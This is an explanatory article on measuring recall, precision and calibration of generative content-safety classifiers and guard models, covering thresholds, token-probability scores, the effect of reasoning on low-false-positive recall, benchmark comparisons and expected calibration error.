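# Recall and calibration of generative content-safety classifiers before unattended deployment

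## What does a generative content-safety classifier decide, and what counts as an error?

A generative content-safety classifier is a language model that reads a message and writes a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Social media companies run these classifiers on posts, and AI companies run them on users' requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Some are guard models, which developers train specifically to judge whether prompts or responses are unsafe. Others are general-purpose language models that an operator prompts with a set of rules. In an unattended deployment, the label takes effect before any person has looked at the item, so the operator needs to know beforehand how much unsafe content the classifier will let through and how far to trust the confidence attached to its labels.

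Software sorted content long before language models did. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, York and McSherry (2026) trace the practice from spam filters and keyword blacklists to hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Facebook described its use of AI against extremist content in 2017. Platforms began relying much more on automation in 2020, when the pandemic reduced their human workforce, and did not return to their earlier practice. York and McSherry count over-removal and discrimination among the harms. They see the main benefit as fewer people having to look at horrific material for a living.

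### From policy and message to label

A generative content-safety classifier takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a simple version in which a developer writes the policy and the model returns a conclusion with its reasoning. For example, a video-game forum might supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site might supply one on fake reviews. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that the policy define its terms, state what violates it and what does not, and include a few borderline examples. The output can be a single character, 1 for a violation and 0 for none, or a short structured record that also names the broken rule and gives a rationale.

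Guard models differ in how much of the decision is fixed in advance. The generative version of Qwen3Guard (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) has nine built-in harm categories and labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral* (2026) takes one yes/no question at a time, such as whether the content promotes violence.

A conventional classifier returns a number, and a cut-off turns the number into a decision. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) uses a small logistic model to estimate the probability that a Bangla prompt is unsafe. The system refuses the prompt if that probability is 0.43 or more, sends it to review if the model gives no class a probability above 0.55, and allows it otherwise. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), by Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, describes a much larger classifier that returns a score for each of 14 harm categories and writes no text. They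 argue that a score lets a team set a threshold to suit its reviewers, whereas a written verdict gives the team no direct way to trade false alarms against detection. Generative classifiers can also provide a score, because they compute probabilities for the words they might write. Shieldstral derives its score from these probabilities and uses a cut-off of 0.5.

A conventional classifier is not given the written policy, as OpenAI explains. It learns from thousands of examples that people labelled under that policy, so changing a rule means retraining it. With a generative classifier that accepts a written policy, the operator edits the text instead. However, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is hard to scale to all the content on a platform.

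### An error needs a policy

A classifier's label can be judged wrong only against a specific policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) illustrates this with 62 pairs of images, labeled separately under each of five policies. An image of a couple embracing is unremarkable in most settings but unsafe under the strictest policy, which forbids physical intimacy.

Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on whether an operator counts its "controversial" label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the prompts of the Aegis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. (F1 combines precision and recall into one score, here out of 100.) On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, loose mode scores higher, at 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. The model is the same, but the benchmarks differ in what they count as unsafe. The Qwen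 Team's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark. An operator would need labelled examples from its own traffic to make that choice.

The reference labels are imperfect too. Ovalle and colleagues took many of their training labels from a jury of language models, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. They also set aside about 16% of the items in public benchmarks because two language models agreed that the original label conflicted with their policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators judged as safe several posts that the social network Bluesky had moderated, and flagged some that it had not. Recall therefore measures agreement with a particular set of labels, and a gap of two or three percentage points between classifiers may be smaller than the disagreement among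 the labellers.

Once the policy and the labels are fixed, a classifier can err by flagging something safe or passing something unsafe. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives an example of each. In the first, a classifier flags a harmless remark that someone makes about themselves. In the second, OLMo-2-7B, an open language model with a low false-alarm rate, passes a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Two other models flag the statement, which contains no slur or profanity.

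### Where the errors land

Under automatic release, content the classifier passes goes out without human review, and a person reviews the rest. Unsafe content that the classifier misses therefore reaches the public. A false alarm delays release and takes up a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can still correct it.

Under automatic blocking, the system withholds or deletes whatever the classifier flags. False alarms then affect members of the public, whose posts vanish or whose questions a chatbot will not answer, and the person affected may be the only one to notice. The EFF post quotes a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that, when extremist content is removed, there is no way to know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing.

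A filter on live traffic usually does both jobs at once, and when it does, both kinds of error take effect without human review. OpenAI blocks unsafe output in real time for image generation and for its video model Sora 2. In some other settings, it runs the check asynchronously so the user does not have to wait, and intervenes afterwards if necessary. Even a correct flag can then come after someone has seen the item.

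Errors are less serious when the classifier sorts logs for reviewers, because the conversations have already taken place and it only decides which ones a person reads. As Ovalle and colleagues point out, a miss leaves harm undetected and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. Neither error exposes the public to anything new, though an undetected offender can continue.

Operators also chain classifiers. OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers to pick out content in a domain of concern and sends only that content to its slower reasoning model. Content that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the chain's recall cannot exceed that of its first stage.

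### One million items

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 items, of which 1% are unsafe. Its classifier flags 90% of the unsafe items and 5% of the safe ones, and the platform releases the rest.

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Safe | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all incoming items that are truly unsafe, here 1%. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, here 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of unsafe items that it passes, which is 1 minus recall, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, here 49,500 of 990,000, or 5%.

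Precision and the false omission rate start from the classifier's decision. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe: 9,000 of 58,500, or 15.4%. The false omission rate is the share of passed items that are truly unsafe: 1,000 of 941,500, or 0.106%. Both depend on prevalence. Writing $\pi$ for prevalence, $R$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f} \qquad \text{false omission rate} = \frac{\pi (1-R)}{\pi (1-R) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

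If prevalence falls to 0.1% and the classifier stays the same, precision drops to 1.8% and the false omission rate to 0.011%. If prevalence rises to 10%, precision rises to 66.7% and the false omission rate to 1.2%. Recall is 90% throughout.

Low precision of this sort occurs in real traffic. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model from 2024, has a precision of 7.82% on texts from Polish users, even when judged by the model's own definition of unsafe. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all flags false. They define prevalence by views rather than by items because items differ greatly in how often they are seen, so one widely viewed miss can count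 for more than thousands that nobody sees.

The false omission rate is the share of released items that are unsafe, about one in 940 in the example. It is the figure that matters most to someone reading the platform, but it is nearly useless for measuring total harm without recall, because unsafe items were rare to begin with. With no classifier at all, 1% of released items would be unsafe. With a recall of 50%, 5,000 unsafe items would be released, and the false omission rate would still be only 0.53%. A team that published only this rate could make a poor classifier look safe. In the example, a tenth of all unsafe content was released, so anyone who submits such content has, on average, a one-in-ten chance of getting it through on each attempt.

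Recall alone misleads in the other direction. At a prevalence of 10%, a classifier with the same 90% recall lets through 10,000 unsafe items, and one in every 87 items that readers see is unsafe.

Accuracy measures neither. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, defines it in a 2026 glossary as the number of correct predictions divided by all predictions. When 99 items in 100 are safe, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the classifier labels the safe ones. The classifier in the example has an accuracy of 94.95%, while one that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99% and a recall of zero.

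An audit of Bluesky's moderation, which mixes automation with human review, shows the same effect in practice. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled 6 of those 27, a recall of 22%, and none of the safe posts. Its accuracy was therefore 97.9%, compared with 97.3% for labelling nothing. With only 27 harmful posts in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%, but even at 41%, most harmful posts went unlabelled.

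### What operators publish

Operators publish precision, which is easier to measure, more often than recall. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company reviews samples of the content it has acted on. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Its overview also gives prevalence for some kinds of violating content, but not recall. Estimating recall requires searching the content the system passed. In the million-item example, a reviewer would read about 940 released items, on average, to find one miss.

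The same errors can look rare or common depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram. In a longer passage reprinted by Social Media Today, Meta says that it removed less than 0.1% incorrectly, and that precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The 0.1% figure is a share of all items, whereas precision is a share of removals, so up to 13% of Instagram removals may have been wrong.

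Some published figures omit the denominator. According to leaked Meta documents cited in a second EFF post from 2026, algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. That could mean that the algorithms deleted 77% of nonviolent Arabic posts, which is a false-positive rate, or that 77% of their deletions in Arabic were mistakes, which implies a precision of 23%.

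In its advice on accrediting tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse content, Ofcom makes the false-positive rate the only mandatory metric. Developers must still show that the tool can detect such content, but reporting recall is optional. This suits a tool whose flags could lead to the removal of lawful speech. If a classifier were used to release content automatically, the same rule would not require developers to report how often it misses harmful content, which is the more dangerous error in that setting.

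### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

The 90% and the 5% in the example come from a single threshold, the score at or above which the classifier flags an item. Each threshold produces a recall and a false-positive rate, and this pair is called an operating point. A lower threshold catches more unsafe items but also flags more safe ones, sometimes many more. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.1 reached high recall on tweets only at very low precision. The other models in that comparison had a similar tradeoff, mainly because tweets that were crude but attacked no protected group closely resembled hate speech.

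AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes how well a classifier separates unsafe items from safe ones across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It does not measure how many unsafe items the classifier misses at the threshold an operator uses, and two classifiers with the same AUROC can have very different recall at a false-positive rate of 5%.

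A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. About 20% of the items that it scores at 0.2, for example, should be unsafe. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUROC measures. In the example, where 1% of the million items are unsafe, a classifier that gave every item a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for telling unsafe items from safe ones. Another classifier might rank every unsafe item above every safe one, and so have a perfect AUROC, but give every item a score between 0.98 and 1. An operator who treated those scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.5 would block all one million items.

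## What does the score behind a generated label mean?

A generative classifier's score comes from the probabilities it computes while writing its label. Language models write text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Before writing each token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. With greedy decoding, a common setting for classifiers, the software prints the most probable token and discards the other probabilities.

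When the next token is the label, an operator can keep the two probabilities that matter and ignore the rest. Writing $z$ for a logit, the score is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The score $p$ depends only on the difference between the two logits. If "safe" leads by 2, $p$ is $1/(1+e^2)$, or 0.12, and the model prints "safe", although a threshold of 0.05 would flag the item. That threshold flags every item on which "safe" leads by 2.94 or less, because a lead of 2.94 gives a score of 0.05. Printing the more likely label is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5. An operator who keeps only the label has accepted that threshold and cannot tell whether "safe" led narrowly or by 10.

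Guard models that write labels do not usually return this score directly. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models adapted to a local language setting, recovers it from the log-probability of the first token, which in the Llama Guard design is the label. The calculation takes more steps when several tokens can stand for one label, or when there are more than two labels. Ovalle and colleagues add the probabilities of all tokens their software accepts as a violating verdict, then divide by the total probability of the tokens it accepts as any verdict. For Qwen3Guard, the numerator includes "controversial" only in strict mode.

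Dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "unsafe" and "safe" hides how likely either label was. A model that is about to begin an explanation instead of a label might give "unsafe" a probability of 0.003 and "safe" 0.001. The score would be 0.75 but would mean very little. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, avoids this by supplying the start of the answer, up to the point where the label belongs, and reading the logits there. The label probabilities then typically add up to nearly 1.

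### The probability of a word

The formula gives the probability that the model's next word is "unsafe" rather than "safe", which need not match how often items with that score are unsafe. Training can bring the two closer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that writes its labels and was trained with cross-entropy on the label tokens. On average, that loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the label frequencies in the training data. But those frequencies depend on the training set's examples, policy and labellers. If half the training examples are unsafe and only 1% of live items are, scores that fit the training set will be too high on live items. A general-purpose model that an operator only prompts with a policy has not had even this training.

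Most current models have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, had models answer multiple-choice science and mathematics questions with a single letter and read the probability of that letter, which is close to how a label-writing classifier works. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral concentrated their probability on one answer, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept theirs spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but they could not check because they had no access to the developers'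 training set-ups.

The score also depends on the text around the item. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the token probability of five open models' answers to factual questions, scoring the same answers in different prompts. The mean probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had produced the answers. The ranking of the answers changed too, and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. This suggests that, for a classifier that takes its policy in the prompt, editing one rule could change every score, including those of items the rule doesn't cover.

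The effect is probably smaller for safety labels than those figures imply. When Kim and Kang switched to multiple-choice questions, which the models answered with a letter, AUROC moved by only 0.043 on average, and calibration shifted little for four of the five models. A choice between "safe" and "unsafe" looks more like that format than like a free-text answer. But the fifth model's calibration still shifted a lot, and an operator cannot know in advance whether its own model's will, so it is sensible to set the threshold using the exact prompt that the classifier will use.

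### Four sources of a score

A score commonly comes from one of four sources: label-token probabilities, a confidence figure the model writes, a count of the verdicts when an operator runs the model several times, or a separate output layer that a developer trains.

| Source | How the score arises | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-token probabilities | Probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe" where the label belongs | Open weights, or an API that returns log-probabilities | Scores often crowd near 0 and 1 |
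| Verbalized confidence | The model writes a number, for example from 0 to 100 | Text output only | Few distinct values |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Share of runs that end in "unsafe" | Text output, random sampling and several runs per item | Cost, and only $k+1$ possible values from $k$ runs |
| Trained classification head | A small output layer turns the model's internal state into a number | Access to the weights, and labelled training data | A new policy usually means new training |

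Verbalized confidence is popular largely because it works with any API. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. A scale from 0 to 20 produced somewhat more informative scores for every model. These questions tested knowledge and mathematics, but classification scores can be just as coarse. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, report that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o returned only 11 and 10 distinct phishing scores on emails.

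Müller and colleagues compared several confidence scores and found that agreement among samples worked best. They generated ten long answers to each question and used the share that agreed on a conclusion as the confidence score. This share matched accuracy well, whereas verbalized confidence and scores computed from the whole answer's token probabilities did not. The method needs ten runs per item and produces scores only in steps of 0.1, so an operator could not set a threshold of 0.05.

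More basically, agreement may not work as well for safety labels because it depends on verdicts varying from run to run, and a guard model's verdicts may hardly vary at all. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) ran the same items five times through a guard model that reasons before each verdict. Any two runs agreed on 97.5% of text items and 92.2% of items with images. For nearly every text item, then, the share of "unsafe" verdicts would be 0 or 1, and the operator would learn no more from several runs than from one.

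A classification head replaces the step in which the model generates text. The model processes the message, and a small layer, often just a weighted sum, turns its final internal state into a number. Another function maps that number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer trains the layer on labelled examples, usually together with the rest of the model. Conventional classifiers work the same way, and they can be miscalibrated too. The head in Na's own guard model, ResponseGuard, was fairly well calibrated after training, but temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, still improved its calibration. A head usually gives a graded score, with enough distinct values between the extremes that an operator can adjust the outcome slightly by moving the threshold. Label-token scores can be graded as well. HaloGuard has no classification head, and its developers still set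 a separate threshold for each label on held-out data.

None of the four scores is a calibrated probability merely because it lies between 0 and 1, so an operator has to check each one against outcomes. Checking one is not enough, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its written confidence is not, or the reverse (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). The same paper reviews the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no calibration figure in any of them. An operator who builds a classifier by prompting such a model therefore has no published figure to start from. A classifier can also rank items well and still be overconfident when it is wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which tests several guard models, reports that Qwen3Guard separates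 unsafe from safe items well but makes more of its mistakes with a confidence above 90% than a rival guard model does.

### What reasoning does to the score

Many newer classifiers reason before they give a verdict. Chegini and colleagues tested how this affects the score when an operator can tolerate very few false alarms. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, on the roughly 127,000 examples that the developers of the guard model GuardReasoner had published. Each example included written reasoning and labels. They then ran the classifier in two modes, reading the label probabilities either after it had written its reasoning or straight away.

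The test covered nine sets of prompts and responses from public safety benchmarks. Chegini and colleagues measured accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5, and recall after raising the threshold enough to keep the false-positive rate within a limit. The averages weight each set by its size.

| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
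| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| Recall at 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by almost four percentage points but cut recall at the 1% false-positive limit by about two thirds. These results are compatible because they come from different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning classifier flagged 15.3% of safe items. To reduce that to 1%, an operator has to raise the threshold above the scores of nearly all those false alarms, and most unsafe items don't score above it either.

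This effect can be extreme, as it was on XSTest, a benchmark designed to provoke false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues count 78 unsafe and 368 safe items in its response set, so a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate allows three false alarms. With reasoning, the classifier flagged 97.4% of the unsafe responses at the default threshold and none at the 1% limit, so at least four safe responses must have scored at least as high as the highest-scoring unsafe one. Without reasoning, it still caught 78.2% at that limit. In a test set this small, a handful of safe items can decide the result.

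To find out where the high scores came from, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the label probabilities there. For one harmless prompt, a Llama model without fine-tuning gave "unsafe" a probability of 9% at the start and 99% by the end. When they averaged these curves over all the false alarms, the probability of "unsafe" rose steadily towards 1 for each of several models. Some of this rise comes from selecting only items that ended as false alarms. But a false alarm only requires a final score above 0.5, so the selection does not explain why the scores finished so close to 1.

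A little probability theory makes the mechanism clearer. If $x$ is the item and $r$ a chain of reasoning that the model might write about it, the overall probability of the label "unsafe" is an average over all possible chains:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$$

After the model has written one chain, the operator can read only $P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$ for that chain. If the chain concludes that the message asks for help with a crime, the next word will almost certainly be "unsafe", even if that conclusion is doubtful. The score therefore leaves out the uncertainty about which conclusion the model would reach. Running the model many times would estimate the average over all chains, but the agreement Na measured between runs suggests that most of these averages would still be near 0 or 1.

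Reasoning corrects some mistakes. Chegini and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B that they had only prompted, and it raised 1,095 false alarms without reasoning. With reasoning, it passed 705 of those items but wrongly flagged 63 that it had previously got right. Reasoning may help an operator who can tolerate the remaining false alarms, but these now look like the surest detections, which is a problem for an operator who needs to remove almost all of them.

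Whether reasoning improves accuracy is less clear than the Apple result suggests. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on the same GuardReasoner data, with and without the reasoning, using three random seeds for each. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na trained one version to write the label directly, while Chegini and colleagues describe a single model that they fine-tuned on reasoning and then stopped from reasoning at test time, which may have put their direct mode at a disadvantage. That mode's higher AUROC also suggests that part of its accuracy deficit came from a poorly suited default threshold.

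Later work, however, has found the same loss of recall. The Apple study found it in three reasoning models prompted without fine-tuning. At the 1% limit, QwQ-32B caught 31.7% of unsafe items without reasoning and 8.1% with it, and K2-Think and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 also lost a large share of their recall. In 2026, Na reported that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning guard model for text and images were at 0 or 1, and that the model kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

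### Written confidence and combined scores

Verbalized confidence gave even lower recall at the 1% limit. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared this verbalized confidence with the label-token score from the same prompt. Without reasoning, average recall was 30.6% with the label-token score and 10.0% with verbalized confidence, which had zero recall on five of the nine sets. With reasoning, average recall fell to 16.8% with the label-token score and rose to 15.5% with verbalized confidence, which still had zero recall on four sets.

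The two kinds of score ranked items similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Ties seem to explain most of the failure. Suppose a model gives its highest unsafe score to 3% of safe items and 60% of unsafe ones. A threshold at that score exceeds a 1% limit on false positives, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so recall drops from 60% to zero with no setting in between. An operator who can accept a 3% false-positive rate would not notice the problem.

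As a remedy, Chegini and colleagues ran each item in both modes and averaged the two label-token scores. A false alarm that scores 0.99 with reasoning but 0.40 without it gets an average of about 0.70, which puts it below unsafe items that score high in both modes. They tested this on safety benchmarks with five prompted models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. At the 1% limit, averaging gave higher recall than either mode alone for three models, by at most 1.3 percentage points. For the other two, recall was lower than in the mode without reasoning. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, recall was 24.1% with reasoning, 36.1% without it and 33.0% for the average. Accuracy for that model was slightly higher with the average than in either mode.

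Averaging therefore mostly protects an operator from picking the worse mode. It requires a full reasoning run and a short direct run for every item. The published safety results do not include the fine-tuned classifier that had lost the most recall. Chegini and colleagues also told the models to write "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. This raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on the ToxicChat benchmark from 21.5% to 40.1%, which was still below its recall in the direct mode.

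### A classifier that writes nothing

Iris Content Guard, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, classifies messages without generating a written label. Ovalle and colleagues kept the first 18 layers of a 32-layer language model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with two classification heads, one for users' requests and one for chatbots' responses. Each head takes the model's internal state at the last token of the message and returns the 14 category scores. Before choosing where to cut the model, they fitted a simple classifier to the internal state at every layer. On a held-out sample of about 500 requests, the classifier at layer 18 separated harmful items from safe ones better than the classifier at layer 32, which the original model used to generate text.

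Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris with seven open models on their own benchmark of 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses. By default, Iris flags an item if any of its 14 scores reaches 0.5. Most of the other models give a written verdict, for which Ovalle and colleagues computed a score from the label tokens. For each model, they then chose one threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe items and another that flagged at most 10%. The table gives F1 at the default decision and recall at each of these limits. The two guard models at the bottom give a verdict without reasoning, and the four models above them reason first.

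| Model | Requests: F1 | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% | Responses: F1 | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% | 87.3% | 80.3% | 31.0% | 78.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 51.2% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 66.1% | 84.4% | 78.6% | 39.5% | 76.2% |
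| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 66.1% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 35.4% | 67.4% |
| Shieldstral | 73.5% | 40.4% | 55.3% | 71.0% | 65.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 78.4% | 43.2% | 57.9% | 73.9% | 66.3% | 78.1% |

On requests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Iris are nearly equal in F1 (88.5% and 88.8%) and in the number of harmful requests they catch at the 10% limit (1,291 and 1,310). At the 5% limit, which allows 85 safe requests to be flagged instead of 171, DeepSeek catches 689 harmful requests (46.6%) and Iris catches 1,162 (78.6%).

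The gap is wider on responses. Iris catches 93.2% at the 5% limit, GLM-5.3-Flash 48.3% and DeepSeek 31.0%. The two guard models that do not reason come second and third, at about 66%, although their F1 is lower than that of the three large general-purpose models. This fits the Apple finding that label tokens can provide a usable score if the model has not reasoned first. But a graded score helps only as far as the classifier ranks items correctly, and on requests the same two guard models do worse than every reasoning model in the table.

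Turning the reasoning down had mixed effects too. At lower settings, Qwen3.8-27B caught 57.2% on responses at the 5% limit, up from 39.5%, and DeepSeek also improved. GLM-5.3-Flash and gpt-oss-safeguard got worse, although Ovalle and colleagues ran gpt-oss-safeguard's two settings on different software builds. An operator who wants to use a reasoning model at a low false-positive rate would have to test each setting.

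The Iris scores are not calibrated probabilities of harm either. The overall score is the highest of the 14 category scores, so even if each of those were perfectly calibrated, it could understate the chance that at least one category applies. If two categories score 0.4 and the rest score zero, that chance could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, but the overall score would be 0.4. The default threshold of 0.5 flags 11.6% of safe requests but 5.8% of safe responses. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to treat this threshold as a starting point and choose their own thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

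The size of the lead also calls for caution, because Reflection built the classifier, wrote the policy and made the benchmark. Iris learned that policy in training, while most of the competing models received it in a prompt and Qwen3Guard applied its own built-in policy. A panel of three language models labelled the responses, and all the conversations are in English. The choice of thresholds matters less. Ovalle and colleagues set them on the same items that they scored, but cross-validation changed no model's recall at the 5% limit by more than 1.2 percentage points.

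The results are closer on public benchmarks. Ovalle and colleagues removed the items whose labels conflicted with their policy. On the remaining items, Iris had an average F1 of 94.1% on requests, against 94.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash, and 93.3% on responses, against 93.9% for DeepSeek. With the original labels, Shieldstral scored slightly higher than Iris on requests and about three points higher on responses. Ovalle and colleagues report only F1 for these benchmarks, so Reflection's own test is the only evidence for the lead at a 5% limit.

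## How well calibrated are these classifiers, and what does recalibration fix?

Researchers usually measure a safety classifier's calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose. With two labels it cannot fall below 0.5, so an item with a score of 0.03 gets the label "safe" with a confidence of 0.97. The tester sorts $N$ items into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

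$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of items in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that the classifier labelled correctly, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the classifier's average confidence on them.

Suppose 100 test items fall into two bins. In the first bin, the classifier's average confidence is 95% across 60 items, and it labels 48 of them (80%) correctly. In the second, its average confidence is 70% across 40 items, and it labels 28 (70%) correctly. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

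Because the formula uses the absolute value of the gap, ECE doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. A classifier that was 80% confident about the 60 items and right about 95% of them would also have an ECE of 9%, despite being underconfident. ECE would also be the same whether the 12 wrong labels in the first bin were all on unsafe items that the classifier passed or all on safe items that it flagged.

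A useless classifier can have an ECE of zero, as in the earlier example where 1% of items are unsafe and every item gets a score of 0.01. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense contrast ECE with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). The Brier score is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the classifier in the example had labelled 37 of the 40 less certain items correctly, ECE would be 18% with two bins but zero with one, because overall average confidence and accuracy would both be 85%. Small bins, by contrast, inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier is 90% confident about each of ten items, its accuracy on them will differ from 90% by an average of 7 percentage points through chance alone.

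### Calibration of guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) was the first broad study of guard models' calibration. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets, using the probabilities of the label tokens as the models' confidence. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues consider an ECE above 10% poor.

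An operator could not have predicted its own ECE from the average for either WildGuard or the first Llama Guard, because each model's ECE varied widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a small set of plainly harmful requests, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The first Llama Guard had the opposite pattern, with 9.0% on OpenAI's benchmark and 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench.

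Liu and colleagues describe the guards as overconfident, and several did give most of their labels a confidence above 90%. But WildGuard's high ECE on one set of jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that a chatbot will answer it, came mostly from underconfidence. Its F1 on that set was 92.8% and its ECE was 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most 13% of its labels were wrong. Overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of wrong labels, so at least 21 of the 35 points must come from labels that were right more often than their confidence implied.

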